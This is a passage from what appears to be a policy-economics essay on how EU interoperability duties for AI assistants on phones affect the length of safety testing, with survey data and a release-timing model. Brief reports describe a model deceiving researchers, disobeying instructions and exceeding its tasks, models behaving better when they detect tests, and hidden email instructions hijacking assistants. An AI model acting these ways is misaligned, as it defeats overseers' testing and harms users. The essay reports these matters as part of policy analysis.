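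They then followed what happened to drugs approved from 1993 to 2007, controlling for the disease, the year, the drug's novelty and the company's experience. For a drug approved in the last two months before its deadline, the odds of a new black-box warning were 3.27 times as high as for other drugs, and the odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons were 6.92 times as high. Judging from records of the FDA's advisory committees, this may be because reviewers saved time in the final stage, when they would normally discuss a drug's label and how to warn doctors about its risks.

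In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli rejected the safety finding. They wrote that the data contained clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious confounding factors (other differences between the drugs that could explain the result). After cleaning the data and adding controls, they found no robust or statistically significant link between time limits and later safety problems. Nardinelli had already taken part in the argument about the 2008 study.

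Later research with a different method supports Carpenter's side. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) examined the informal deadlines that regulators set themselves to finish pending work. Approvals surge at the end of the month, before major holidays and above all in December, which accounts for about 20% of approvals because of its pre-holiday surges, according to NBER's *Exploring the Timing of Reviews and Approvals of New Drugs* (2020). Drugs approved in these surges were linked to more hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths than drugs approved at other times, but this is a comparison of different drugs, not an experiment. It is well established that approvals bunch before deadlines, but the size of the harm is uncertain, and the FDA considers it an open question whether there is any.

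For AI assistants on Android, the closest counterpart to an FDA review is certification. Its four-week limit is much shorter than the FDA's six months, although checking an assistant against published criteria is a smaller job than judging a new drug. A reviewer who runs out of time can also reject the application. Carpenter and colleagues point out that a rejection just before the deadline returns the work to the company and does little damage to the FDA's reputation. Google has a further reason to reject applicants, because their assistants compete with Gemini. Time pressure could therefore keep out safe assistants as well as let in unsafe ones. Google cannot use a rejection to avoid its own deadline in August 2027.

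The finding about December is also relevant to the release-day rule. A company may be legally free to postpone a launch but have already promised it for its annual conference or planned it for the next major version of its operating system. If the company treats that date as fixed, any extra work for competitors takes up time in the weeks before it.

### Launching on the company's own products first

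A simultaneity duty does remove one form of testing, even when the company chooses the release date. Without the duty, a company that controls both the phone and the assistant can give a new function to its own assistant first, watch what happens with real users, and open it to others later. Google introduced Gemini's ability to operate apps in roughly this way.

Such a rollout makes faults easier to trace. If Gemini orders the wrong item, Google can inspect both the assistant and the software underneath it. It can also respond quickly by changing which apps Gemini may operate. If four competing assistants start on the same day, a fault may lie in any of them or in the access point they share, and Google needs the other companies' help to locate it.

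iDrop News' *Europe Orders Apple to Open Nearly All iPhone ‘Connectivity’ Features* concludes from the 2025 decision that Apple may no longer introduce such features more cautiously. On this reading, Apple must have full security and clear documentation ready on the first day. That is correct for a launch on Apple's products alone. It goes too far if it means that every launch has to be a full one, because the rule requires equal conditions and a small launch can be equal. A new form of screen automation could work only in food-delivery apps for its first three months, for Gemini and for everyone else. The limit would probably have to be part of the function itself, since the draft for Apple barred restrictions on how outsiders may use a feature. Whether the Commission would accept such a limit is uncertain.

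A company can still release a function first in its own products in the United States, where the duty does not apply. It can then use what American users discover to improve the European launch, though those users bear the early risk. Some faults, such as a weakness to attacks written in Polish or a confusing payment screen in a German banking app, will not show up until Europeans use the function.

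Competitors can replace part of the lost testing, since they test their own access and have a strong interest in finding faults before their customers do. But they will test their own assistants most closely, and a rival that finds a weakness in Gemini has less reason to report it quickly.

### Dropping a feature after a beta

Testing is useful only if the developer can act on a bad result, and Apple claims that the DMA has taken away some of its freedom to do so. It made this claim in 2025 at a public Commission workshop, where gatekeepers explain how they comply and outsiders can ask questions. According to Wolters Kluwer's summary, *Apple’s Second DMA Compliance Workshop*, Apple's lawyers said that before the DMA the company dropped some features after releasing them in a beta, even when it had invested heavily in them, because of how they performed or because they fell short of its privacy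 and security standards. The lawyers said that the specification decisions now require Apple to ship its solutions regardless of how they perform in real-life testing.

The decisions do not support the claim that the duty directly takes testing time away from a new function. The draft for Apple gives the example of an update that lets users start screen mirroring through an AI assistant. Suppose Apple decides in March to add this, gives competitors a beta in June, and discovers in July that a hidden instruction in an email can make Siri show a private screen on somebody else's television. Apple can still drop the function, because both the draft and the final decision make the duty to share depend on Apple's own products getting the function, and here none does.

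Dropping the function would still be harder for Apple than before. The draft required early notice, so some competitors may already have started work, and Apple would have to disappoint them and perhaps explain why. A company in this position might put off any formal decision to add a function until it had finished most of its testing. It would then be freer to change its mind, but competitors would get less warning.

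The claim is much stronger for functions that Apple's products already have. For example, Apple must open nearby headphone pairing to other manufacturers by a fixed date. If a beta of that access goes badly, Apple must fix it and cannot abandon the project, unless perhaps it also removes the function from its own headphones, which would anger customers.

Apple's lawyers were answering a question about this kind of access, so their comparison was uneven. They compared Apple's old freedom to drop its own experiments with its present duty to open functions it had already judged safe enough to sell. The phrase about real-life testing is also too strong. The draft made all access for competitors subject to Apple's usual practices, including beta testing, and Apple may restrict access where the system's integrity strictly requires it. A bad test can therefore change how Apple opens an existing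 function, but it will rarely excuse Apple from opening it.

### Extra work for the same engineers

Preparing a function for other companies takes effort even when no date changes. Under the draft for Apple, for example, the company would have had to build a directory into iOS that links each manufacturer's devices to their Bluetooth signals and companion apps, so that nearby pairing would work for all headphones. Its solution for notifications had to work without changes to the apps that send them, so Apple would have needed to check it with existing apps.

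On Android, the European Commission says, Google must do this work for other manufacturers' phones too and may not shift it onto them.

The most plausible way for a release-day rule to reduce testing directly is by taking up engineers' time. If ten engineers have six weeks to test a function, and preparing access for competitors takes 15 of their 60 combined weeks, 45 remain for testing unless the company hires more people or postpones the launch by a week and a half. This effect depends on a shortage of staff, which a company as rich as Apple or Google can reduce with money and planning, though engineers who know a particular part of the system may be hard to find.

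Apple told the workshop that it had set up a separate engineering team for interoperability requests. Not all of the team's time goes to useful access. According to Apple, up to 60% of the requests it had received were redundant or fell outside the law, and some were for functions that did not exist.

Gatekeepers do not have to fully test each competing assistant, because its developer is responsible for that. The difficult part is testing how the products behave together. Five assistants that can run at the same time form ten pairs, and a fault might occur in only one pair. Google's extra year for simultaneous wake words is consistent with such combinations being harder to get right.

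Apple's decision to withhold Siri AI has taken testing opportunities away from app developers in Europe. Noel133708, an EU-based developer who builds apps for users in several markets, described the problem on Apple's developer forum in *Supported end-to-end testing route for EU-based developers targeting Siri AI*. Simulators and automated checks can test parts of an app, but they cannot show whether Siri AI finds the right action on a real iPhone, asks for missing details, handles errors or requests confirmation. An Apple engineer replied with a link to the form for interoperability requests, which does not answer the question.

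The gap can affect safety outside Europe. A company in Berlin might offer a payment app to Americans without having seen how Siri AI asks them to confirm a transfer. Article 6(7) does not prohibit developers from testing, so they lose this chance to test because Apple chose not to offer the assistant in the EU, even as a test version for developers. Apple might answer that releasing a version to EU developers could itself cause the sharing duty to apply.

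### How long AI companies test, and what decides it

A rule can only take time away from testing if the company would otherwise have spent that time testing. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing of its models from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The newspaper's sources, eight people familiar with the matter, also described less thorough tests with fewer resources, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers had six months for GPT-4, which was released in 2023. By 2025 some had less than a week, and one told the newspaper that this was "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

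OpenAI had no duty to share new functions, but its testing window still shrank, which the reports linked to competition with Google, Meta and xAI. The evidence consists of anonymous accounts from one company, and an update to an existing model may need less testing than a new generation. Still, it shows that a very short window can arise without such a duty, so a short window at Apple or Google would not by itself prove that the duty caused it.

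More recently, OpenAI cancelled a planned release because of test results. It had released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and two further models later that month, and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises the Wall Street Journal's reporting on the internal tests, in which the model did not follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

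OpenAI was releasing models every few weeks but could still stop one of them, because nobody else had set the date. A release-day rule would also have allowed this, since a company owes competitors nothing for a product it never launches. If the law had set a fixed delivery date, OpenAI would have had to fix the model in time or break the law. No such date applies to AI models today. Even where Google must let competitors use the small models on Android phones, the duty covers models it has already installed and opened to outsiders.

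In May 2025, Google demonstrated Gemini's ability to operate a user's apps. The function reached phones ten months later, a longer gap than the shortest model tests would suggest. Google has not said how much of that time went into safety. It has 54 weeks to open Android, which is not obviously short by comparison, although it has to open eleven features in that time.

The time a developer needs also depends on whether its tests are reliable. Some models recognise when they are being tested and may behave better than they would with real users. Running the same test for another month does not help, because the model can recognise it each time. Developers have to build more realistic tests, compare the model's behaviour with and without signs of a test, or study what happens inside the model. This will probably lengthen the testing window, depending on how quickly developers can invent such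 methods. Models' ability to recognise tests also makes a limited beta more useful, because the requests and consequences there are real. In the EU, a gatekeeper may have to let competitors take part at that stage.

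## How much firms rely on being first

A simultaneity duty lets a gatekeeper test for as long as it likes, but removes the period when only its own products have a new function. How much the gatekeeper loses depends on appropriability, its ability to keep the profit from an innovation. Firms protect that profit through patents, secrecy, a strong sales network, or being first.

A simultaneity duty, which opens the phone to rivals on launch day, matters more in industries where firms profit more from being first than from patents. If a company has strong patents on its AI assistant, rivals still can't copy the assistant when the phone is opened to them, but a company whose only advantage was being first has nothing left to protect it.

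### What managers say protects their profits

Economists have mostly studied how much firms rely on being first by asking managers. *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (Levin, Klevorick and colleagues, 1987) reports the results of the Yale survey of 650 research executives in 130 American manufacturing industries. The executives rated six ways of protecting new products and processes, from 1 ("not at all effective") to 7 ("very effective"). They described what was typical in their industry, so they didn't have to reveal their own firm's practices.

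For new products, sales and service efforts had the highest average score, 5.6. Lead time scored 5.4, and moving quickly down the learning curve, which means improving with experience before others can, scored 5.1. Patents scored 4.3 as protection against copying, and secrecy scored 3.6. For new production processes, lead time scored highest and patents lowest.

Drug makers were the main exception, rating product patents at 6.5, while computer makers rated them at 3.4. Levin and colleagues think patents work well in chemistry because a firm can easily show that two molecules are identical, while two complicated machines may do the same job in different ways. In 1984 Congress extended drug patents to make up for the time that regulation adds before a drug can be sold, but an AI developer that relies on its lead time cannot get back the weeks it spends testing.

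Lead time mattered even where patents worked well. In the 42 industries where product patents worked best, lead time scored 5.7, about the same as in the industries that relied on it without strong patents. Firms with good patents seem to value a head start just as much, but they can rely on their patents if they lose it.

*Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) reports a larger survey, run from Carnegie Mellon University. In 1994, managers of 1,478 research laboratories in US manufacturing reported what share of their recent innovations each method had protected effectively. They said lead time had been effective for 53% of product innovations, secrecy for 51% and patents for 35%. Secrecy had been the weakest protection for products in the earlier Yale survey.

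Both surveys mainly covered large manufacturers. The 2008 Berkeley survey, reported in *High Technology Entrepreneurs and the Patent System* (Graham and colleagues, 2009), covered more than 1,300 technology companies, none more than ten years old. About 700 made software, which makes them the closest group to today's AI developers. Pamela Samuelson, one of the researchers, wrote in *Communications of the ACM* that the software companies ranked being first to market highest and patents lowest among seven ways to gain a competitive advantage. Biotechnology companies ranked patents first.

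Two-thirds of the software companies had no patents and were not seeking any. On a scale from 0 (no incentive) to 3 (strong incentive), the companies rated patents 0.96 as an incentive to invent new products and 0.93 as an incentive to bring them to market. Those that applied for patents often did so to appeal to investors.

The most recent figures come from a US Census Bureau survey of more than 40,000 businesses a year. *Innovation, Patenting and Appropriability* (Mezzanotti and Simcoe, 2025) analyses the results for 2008 to 2015. Only 5% of businesses rated ordinary patents as somewhat or very important to them, and 14% rated trade secrets that way. Most of these businesses do no research, though. Firms with patents make up 1.4% of the total but account for 87% of research spending. In information technology, 15% of firms considered patents important and 38% considered trade secrets important.

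The table uses each survey's own scale, so only numbers in the same row are comparable. Complementary assets are the other things a firm needs to make money from an innovation, such as factories, sales staff and customer service.

| Survey and measure | Lead time | Secrecy | Patents | Complementary assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale, new products (score from 1 to 7) | 5.4 | 3.6 | 4.3 | 5.6 (sales and service) |
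| Yale, new processes (score from 1 to 7) | 5.1 | 4.3 | 3.5 | 4.6 (sales and service) |
| Carnegie Mellon, new products (share of innovations protected) | 53% | 51% | 35% | 46% (manufacturing), 43% (sales and service) |
| Berkeley, software start-ups (rank out of 7) | 1st | Between 3rd and 6th | 7th | 2nd |
| Census Bureau, all businesses (share calling it important) | Not asked | 14% | 5% | Not asked |

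For products, lead time ranked first or second in every survey that asked about it. For production processes, it ranked first in the Yale survey but third in the Carnegie Mellon survey, behind secrecy and manufacturing. The Census Bureau did not ask about lead time, so the best evidence on it in software is from 2008, long before AI assistants could operate a phone.

Apple and Google also differ from the typical software start-up. *Innovation and appropriability*, the researchers' summary, reports that the largest firms in the Census data considered patents about three times as important as the smallest did. A gatekeeper may therefore have more legal protection than the Berkeley results suggest.

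### How quickly rivals catch up

The value of a head start also depends on how long it lasts. In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published data from 100 American firms on how quickly technical information reaches competitors. Rivals generally knew about a decision to develop something within 12 to 18 months. They learned in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year.

Under the draft measures for Apple described earlier, rival watchmakers would learn of a new function as soon as Apple decided to add it. By Mansfield's figures, firms without such a duty could expect to keep a development decision secret for a year or more. Early notice can therefore take away part of a company's lead before the product exists.

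Rivals that know how a product works still have to build their own. *Imitation Costs and Patents* (Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner, 1981) covers 48 new products. On average, an imitation cost about 65% as much as the original and took about 70% as long. Rivals imitated about 60% of the successful patented products within four years. Patents raised the cost of imitation by 30 percentage points in drugs but by only 7 in electronics.

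Levin and colleagues found similar effects when they asked the executives in their survey about the cost and time of copying. In 85 of 129 industries, the median answer was that rivals could duplicate a typical unpatented product within a year. A major unpatented product usually took one to three years to duplicate. The executives thought that only a few firms could copy an innovation, typically three to five for a major one.

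Executives in the Yale survey rated lead time about as effective where imitation was fast and cheap as where it was slow and expensive. No significant correlation between these ratings and the time or cost of imitation was above 0.15. A firm that is alone on the market for only a few months may still win customers who stay, or gain experience that its rivals lack. Short leads in AI therefore do not prove that developers care little about being first.

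### Leads between AI developers

Individual AI functions have spread quickly between firms. In October 2024, Anthropic released a beta of an assistant that can operate a computer. OpenAI released Operator, which works in a web browser, three months later, and Google DeepMind opened its own preview a year after Anthropic, in October 2025. Both competitors may have begun work before Anthropic's launch.

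Whole models can spread quickly too. OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, in September 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well as o1 on mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek also published R1's weights, so anyone with suitable computers could run it.

Researchers often use such open-weight models to measure how long a lead lasts. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best models of any kind. According to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the leading open-weight model on 3 December was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

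These comparisons probably overstate how far the leader is ahead of its nearest competitor, which may keep its own weights private. They could also understate the lead, because they cover only released models. A developer that has spent four months testing a better model in private is further ahead than its products suggest. Benchmarks also leave out much of what makes an assistant useful on a phone, such as speed, reliability and battery use.

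Even so, AI leads are much shorter than the one to three years that most industries in the Yale survey reported for major innovations, so testing uses up a larger share of the lead. Six weeks of testing takes about 6% of a two-year lead but 46% of a 13-week lead.

One reason for the short leads is distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. The developer's model can acquire some of the stronger model's abilities this way, without the developer having access to the stronger model's weights. The executives in the Yale survey considered reverse engineering, or taking a rival's product apart to see how it works, one of the best ways to learn about a new product. Distillation is similar, but the imitator needs only the product's answers.

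Reuters reported on distillation in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026). The practice is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The size of the effect remains uncertain because the official's government has an interest in the dispute and the other two sources are close to the companies concerned.

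Distillation is a form of technology sharing that happens without any legal mandate, and usually against the wishes of the company whose model is used. It starts when outsiders can use the model, so longer testing before release delays it.

The Android decision probably adds little to this problem. A competitor could try to learn from the answers of a phone's small models, but developers can already pay for answers from much stronger models over the internet.

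### What an access duty takes away

An access duty that ends exclusivity on launch day removes only the part of a firm's head start that comes from controlling the device, so some of the reward for innovating remains. Levin and colleagues describe lead time as something innovators get naturally, because others need time to catch up.

Suppose rivals need *b* weeks after the launch to build an equivalent function, and the platform's owner keeps the access point closed for *a* weeks. Rivals need both the technology and the access, so the exclusive period is the longer of the two:

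*E* = max(*a*, *b*).

If *b* is 20 weeks and *a* is 54, the owner is alone on the market for 54 weeks. A simultaneity duty reduces *a* to zero, but the owner still has the 20 weeks from its technical lead. If rivals already have the technology, *b* is also zero and the owner has no exclusive period.

A company therefore loses most from access sharing when its advantage comes from controlling the device, as may be true of Apple with Siri AI and Google with screen automation. The Android decision still lets Google keep existing functions exclusive for up to twelve and a half months, about four times Epoch AI's estimate of the lag behind the best models.

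Under an access duty, a company with a real technical lead would keep most of that lead unless competitors got early notice. If they hear about a function six months before the launch and get a beta three months later, they can do much of their 20 weeks of work in advance. The loss then depends on how much the notice reveals. Describing the access point reveals less than describing how the assistant uses it.

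Technology sharing would also reduce *b*. The value managers place on lead time is therefore a stronger argument against requiring firms to hand over model weights than against requiring them to open a phone.

### How far the ratings can be trusted

The economist Zvi Griliches commented on the Yale survey when it was published and doubted that one manager's rating of 5 meant the same as another's. Answers varied widely even within an industry. He also objected that questions about lead time or good service are about different ways of succeeding, so a manager who calls lead time effective may mean only that it is good to be ahead.

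The ratings for lead time are more reliable than this criticism suggests. In Griliches's own analysis, they differed between industries by more than chance would explain, while those for secrecy, learning and service mostly did not. The later surveys used different scales and samples, which also makes it less likely that lead time ranked high because of how Levin and colleagues asked.

Whether better protection leads firms to spend more on research is less clear. When Levin, Cohen and Mowery compared industries in 1985, none of the Yale measures of appropriability (how well firms can capture the returns from their innovations) on its own explained research spending as a share of sales. Industries with a more effective form of protection did introduce new products and processes faster. Levin and colleagues suggest that good protection may discourage imitative research more than it encourages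 original work. Weaker protection could therefore make an industry less innovative even if its research spending does not fall, and spending figures alone are weak evidence of what happens to testing.

The surveys also cover new products and processes as a whole, while a simultaneity duty usually covers a single function, such as a new way for an assistant to read the screen. Losing exclusivity over one function among hundreds may hardly matter, but it could matter a great deal if people choose an assistant for that function and then stay with it for years.

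A platform owner keeps other advantages in either case. Within legal limits, it decides which assistant comes with the phone, and it has a brand, shops, support staff and existing users. Sales and service scored even higher than lead time for new products in the Yale survey, and a simultaneity duty leaves them largely unaffected. Apple also earns money from iPhones whose owners prefer a competitor's assistant. A gatekeeper therefore loses less when exclusivity ends than a start-up with only one product and no shops.

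The Yale executives also rated how important compulsory licences were as a limit on the value of patents, with 7 meaning very important. The average for products was 2.8, the lowest of eight possible limits. This could be because courts seldom ordered such licences, or because the patents were not worth much. In industries where patents give little protection, firms lose little when they are ordered to license them. Firms that coped well with compulsory licences might still react strongly to a simultaneity duty, because it would cut into their time alone on the market, which protects them more.

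### Being first and being careful

None of these researchers asked managers how much their firms spent on safety, how long they tested, or whether they had ever released something early to stay ahead. The ratings show that firms benefit from being first, which gives them a reason to hurry, but not how often they cut testing short to do so. A manager could give lead time the full 7 points and still refuse to release a dangerous product, because an accident would damage the brand and customer relationships, which managers rated just as highly.

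*Endogenous Appropriability* (Gans and Stern, 2017) addresses the question more directly, with a theoretical model of start-ups. A founder can try to control an idea, for example with a patent, or can get to market and learn from doing business. If the founder learns enough that way, skipping the patent can be the better choice even when the patent is free. This choice is linked to whether the founder sells a "minimal viable product", a first version with just enough features to be useful, or waits until the product is more capable and reliable.

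A start-up that depends on learning from customers plausibly has more reason to release an early version. If its product is an AI assistant that can spend money or read private messages, reliability is partly a matter of safety. But the start-up can also learn from a small beta with strict limits, as Anthropic did with its first 1,000 browser users.

Comparing industries does not show whether relying on being first shortens testing either. Drug companies have the strongest patents and test their products for years, while software companies rely on being first and often release unfinished versions. But patents may have little to do with how long drug companies test, since the law requires them to test before they sell and a faulty drug usually does more harm than a faulty app.

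## How losing the exclusive period changes the release date

A developer that tests for one more week sells its product for one week less. It loses more revenue from that delay if it would have been alone on the market than if competitors would have had the same function anyway. Under a simultaneity duty, the developer shares every week on the market with competitors, so it earns less from the function but also loses less by testing for longer. A small model shows the conditions under which this effect disappears or reverses.

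### A model of the release date

This model is an illustration with invented numbers. A developer has a working version in week 0, tests it for *T* weeks and then releases it. A rival already has the technology but lacks access to the phone function it needs. In week 20, it finds a way to work without that access. After week 52, newer products replace both. The developer earns *m* = €4 million a week while it is alone on the market and *d* = €1 million a week once it shares the market.

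When dangerous faults reach users, the developer pays for compensation and repairs and loses customers. After *T* weeks of testing, it expects these losses to total *D*·exp(−λ*T*), where *D* = €80 million is the expected loss with no testing and λ = 0.25 is the weekly rate at which testing finds faults. Each week of testing removes about 22% of the remaining expected loss, so the first week saves €17.7 million and the twelfth only €1.1 million.

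Without a duty, the developer's profit before development costs is

*m*(20 − *T*) + *d*(52 − 20) − *D*·exp(−λ*T*).

One more week of testing costs it *m* in lost sales and saves it about λ*D*·exp(−λ*T*) in harm. It does best to stop when the two are equal, which gives

*T* = ln(λ*D*/*m*)/λ = ln(20/4)/0.25 = 6.4 weeks.

Under the duty, competitors are on the market from launch day, so profit is *d*(52 − *T*) − *D*·exp(−λ*T*). A week of delay now costs only *d*, and the best testing time is

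*T* = ln(λ*D*/*d*)/λ = ln(20/1)/0.25 = 12.0 weeks.

| Weeks of testing | Expected cost of harm (€ million) | Profit without the duty (€ million) | Profit with the duty (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 29.4 | 66.6 | 18.6 |
| 6.4 | 16.2 | **70.2** | 29.4 |
| 8 | 10.8 | 69.2 | 33.2 |
| 12 | 4.0 | 60.0 | **36.0** |
| 16 | 1.5 | 46.5 | 34.5 |

The duty to share reduces the incentive to race even if testing time stays the same. If company policy fixes testing at eight weeks, releasing a week earlier would add about €3.1 million to the expected cost of harm. Without the duty, the extra week of sales brings in €4 million, so the company would gain €0.9 million. With the duty, the extra week brings in €1 million, so the company would lose €2.1 million.

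The duty adds ln(*m*/*d*)/λ weeks of testing, or 5.5 weeks in the example. The increase depends on how much more an exclusive week is worth than a shared one, and the example's fourfold difference is large. If sharing reduced weekly profit only from €4 million to €3 million, the developer would add just over one week. Apple may be closer to this case, because it also earns money from the phone itself.

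The developer also loses little if it misses the best date by a week or two. Without the duty, testing for 8 weeks instead of 6.4 costs it about €1 million out of €70 million. A promised launch date or a cautious chief executive could easily outweigh that, so the model predicts the direction of the change more reliably than the number of weeks.

### When waiting is still expensive

The duty reduces what the developer loses by waiting only if rivals already have a product to put on the phone. If the rival in the example needed until week 20 to build its assistant, the developer would still face no competition until then and would test for 6.4 weeks with or without the duty. Technology sharing could change the release date even in that case.

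The result also depends on what ends the exclusive period. In the example, the rival arrives in week 20 no matter when the developer launches, so every week of testing shortens the exclusive period by a week. If the rival instead starts copying only when it sees the finished product, and takes 14 weeks, the developer gets 14 weeks alone whenever it launches. Each week of delay then costs it only the €1 million it would have earned in one of the shared weeks at the end, and it already tests for 12 weeks without a duty to share. Requiring it to share from the first day would reduce its profit by €42 million without changing the release date.

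Apple's proposal to phase in access for competitors over the 18 months after Siri AI's launch resembles this second case. A head start that runs from launch day gives a company much less reason to hurry than one that ends on a fixed date.

Sharing does not remove every advantage of an early launch. A customer who gets a useful assistant in March may not look at another phone in June, and Apple and Google compete for phone buyers even if each opens its own system to every assistant. The managers who rated lead time so highly may have been thinking of such customers. If these advantages are worth another *f* a week, the best testing time under the duty becomes ln(λ*D*/(*d* + *f*))/λ. With *f* at €1 million, the developer in the example tests for 9.2 weeks instead of 12. With *f* at €3 million, testing time falls back to 6.4 weeks and the duty has no effect.

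The duty to share may also make competitors hurry. Many users will try the new function for the first time on launch day, and if a competitor's assistant doesn't support it until eight weeks later, they may already have chosen another. The gatekeeper sets the launch date, so competitors face a fixed deadline and may cut final testing short to meet it. The same rule could therefore lead the gatekeeper to test for longer and competitors to test for less time.

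### Less profit and fewer projects

Longer testing does not make up for the lost sales. In the example, the duty cuts the developer's best possible profit, before development costs, from about €70 million to €36 million. If the function costs €50 million to develop, the developer expects to gain €20 million without the duty and lose €14 million with it, so with the duty it will not start the project. The same is true of any project that costs between €36 million and €70 million, while cheaper ones go ahead with more testing.

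A company that sells worldwide can recover its development costs in the United States and Asia, so for Europe it only has to decide whether sales there justify the cost of opening the function to competitors. If Apple could earn €36 million from a function in the EU, but building safe access for competitors cost €40 million, it would keep the function out of Europe. This fits Apple's decision on Siri AI, whether the reason was expensive engineering or low profit from a shared product.

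Lower profit could also mean fewer testers, which in the model would reduce λ, the speed at which testing finds faults. When the developer chooses its best release date, the expected cost of the remaining faults is *m*/λ without the duty and *d*/λ with it, or €16 million and €4 million in the example. If budget cuts under the duty reduced λ from 0.25 to 0.15, the developer would test for 16.6 weeks and release a product with €6.7 million of expected harm. Testing would be slower but last longer, and the product would still be safer than without the duty. Testing would have to become four times slower to eliminate this advantage.

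### Who pays for the harm

So far, the developer has paid for the same harm with and without the duty. Sharing may change that, and then the result can reverse. Let *k* be the part of the original harm that the developer still pays for once competitors have the function. Its best testing time under the duty is then

*T* = ln(λ*kD*/*d*)/λ.

The duty to share lengthens testing only if *k* is greater than *d*/*m*. For example, if sharing cuts the developer's weekly profit to a quarter, testing takes longer only if the developer still pays for more than a quarter of the harm it would have paid for without sharing.

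| Part of the original harm that the developer pays for under the duty | Best testing time |
|---|---|
| All of it | 12.0 weeks |
| Half | 9.2 weeks |
| A quarter | 6.4 weeks (the same as without the duty) |
| A tenth | 2.8 weeks |

The most ordinary reason for *k* to fall is that users leave. If three-quarters of them switch to other assistants, a fault in the developer's own assistant hurts a quarter as many people. If weekly profit falls from €4 million to €1 million only because those users left, profit and harm shrink by the same factor, and the developer still tests for 6.4 weeks. The duty lengthens testing only if the developer also earns less from each remaining user, for example because competition forces it to cut its price. If half the users leave and profit per user halves, the best testing time is 9.2 weeks.

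*k* can also fall because nobody can tell whose fault an accident was. Suppose an assistant follows a hidden instruction in an email and transfers money to a criminal. The assistant's developer may blame the phone's access point, the phone's maker may blame the assistant, and both may blame the banking app. A gatekeeper can also say that the law forced it to open the access point. If customers and courts accept such excuses, each company pays for only a small part of the harm that its testing could have prevented.

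Sharing could also lengthen testing, because a gatekeeper may bear more harm than before. Many people will blame the company whose name is on the phone, whichever assistant they were using, and Google takes on some responsibility when it certifies a competitor's assistant. If a gatekeeper bore one and a half times the original harm, the best testing time in the example would rise to 13.6 weeks. The gatekeeper would spend the extra weeks testing the access point and its interaction with other companies' products, as well as its own assistant.

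A small competitor has less reason to test because it cannot pay more in damages than it owns. If it would go bankrupt at €8 million, it treats an €80 million accident as an €8 million one. With €1 million of weekly profit, it would test for 2.8 weeks. It poses no danger through the access point until the duty gives it access, so the duty can add a poorly tested assistant to the phone even while the gatekeeper tests its own for longer.

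No study has measured *k* for AI assistants. Whether a simultaneity duty lengthens or shortens testing could depend more on *k* than on any of the duty's terms.

### Waiting games and races

In the model, one developer chooses a release date while its rival's date stays fixed. In *R&D Rivalry with Licensing or Imitation*, Katz and Shapiro (1987) analysed two firms that react to each other, either of which could develop an innovation that then spreads through licences or copying. They found that the firm that did not innovate may benefit from its rival's discovery. Industry leaders would tend to develop minor innovations, but major ones only if imitation was difficult.

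Femminis and Martini point out in *Spillovers, disclosure lags, and incentives to innovate* (2007) that Katz and Shapiro assumed an extreme case, in which the second firm can adopt the new technology for free as soon as the first has invested. Being second can then be better than being first, so each firm has a reason to wait for the other to invest.

The cost of imitation determines whether firms wait for each other or race. *Dynamic competition and intellectual property rights in a model of product development* (Billette de Villemeur, Ruble and Versaevel, 2019) models two identical firms that choose when to invest in a new product while demand for it grows unpredictably. If imitation is very cheap, each firm holds back in the hope of going second, and the product comes late. If imitation is very expensive, each tries to invest first, and the product comes early. At one intermediate imitation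 cost, the firms neither stall nor rush, and their combined expected profit is highest. Stalling is more likely if demand grows fast and fluctuates a lot, which plausibly describes the market for AI assistants.

Studies of the drug industry fit the second half of this theory, since they have linked protection from imitators to earlier launches. Billette de Villemeur and colleagues cite one study in which companies launched drugs faster when it was costlier for rivals to invent around them, and another in which new drugs reached countries with more extensive patent protection considerably sooner. But drug companies must finish safety trials before any launch, so these differences in timing are probably weak evidence about testing.

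A waiting game requires two firms that could each go first. Access sharing doesn't create one between Apple and the maker of a competing assistant, because only Apple can add a new function to the iPhone's operating system. Apple and Google could each wait for the other to invent something worth copying, but neither has to share its phone functions with the other's operating system. A waiting game is much more plausible under technology sharing. If every laboratory had to share a new model's weights on the day of release, each could save the cost of training by waiting for another laboratory's model.

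A firm in a waiting game delays at the investment stage, so it has no working version to test in the meantime. A product that arrives two years late for this reason may have had six weeks of testing or none.

Femminis and Martini summarise an older model by Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole that comes closer to a simultaneity duty. Two firms can adopt a new technology whose cost falls over time. In one outcome, the second firm will wait a long time before it follows, so being first is very profitable and the first firm invests very early to avoid losing its place. In the other, the second firm would copy at once, so neither can get ahead and both wait for the date that is best for them jointly. A duty to share on launch day similarly rules out a lead, but by law instead of fast copying.

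Femminis and Martini added a disclosure lag, the time before the second firm learns enough from the first to cut its own costs. The first firm's advantage lasts only as long as this lag. They found a third outcome between the early and late ones, in which the prospect of cheap imitation makes the race to be first less intense. The early notice in the draft measures for Apple would have made the lag negative, because competitors would have learned of a function before its release. Femminis and Martini also cite 1992 work by Michael Riordan, in which regulation of prices and market entry reduces the first innovator's profit and delays adoption. The delay can benefit society if firms would otherwise adopt too early.

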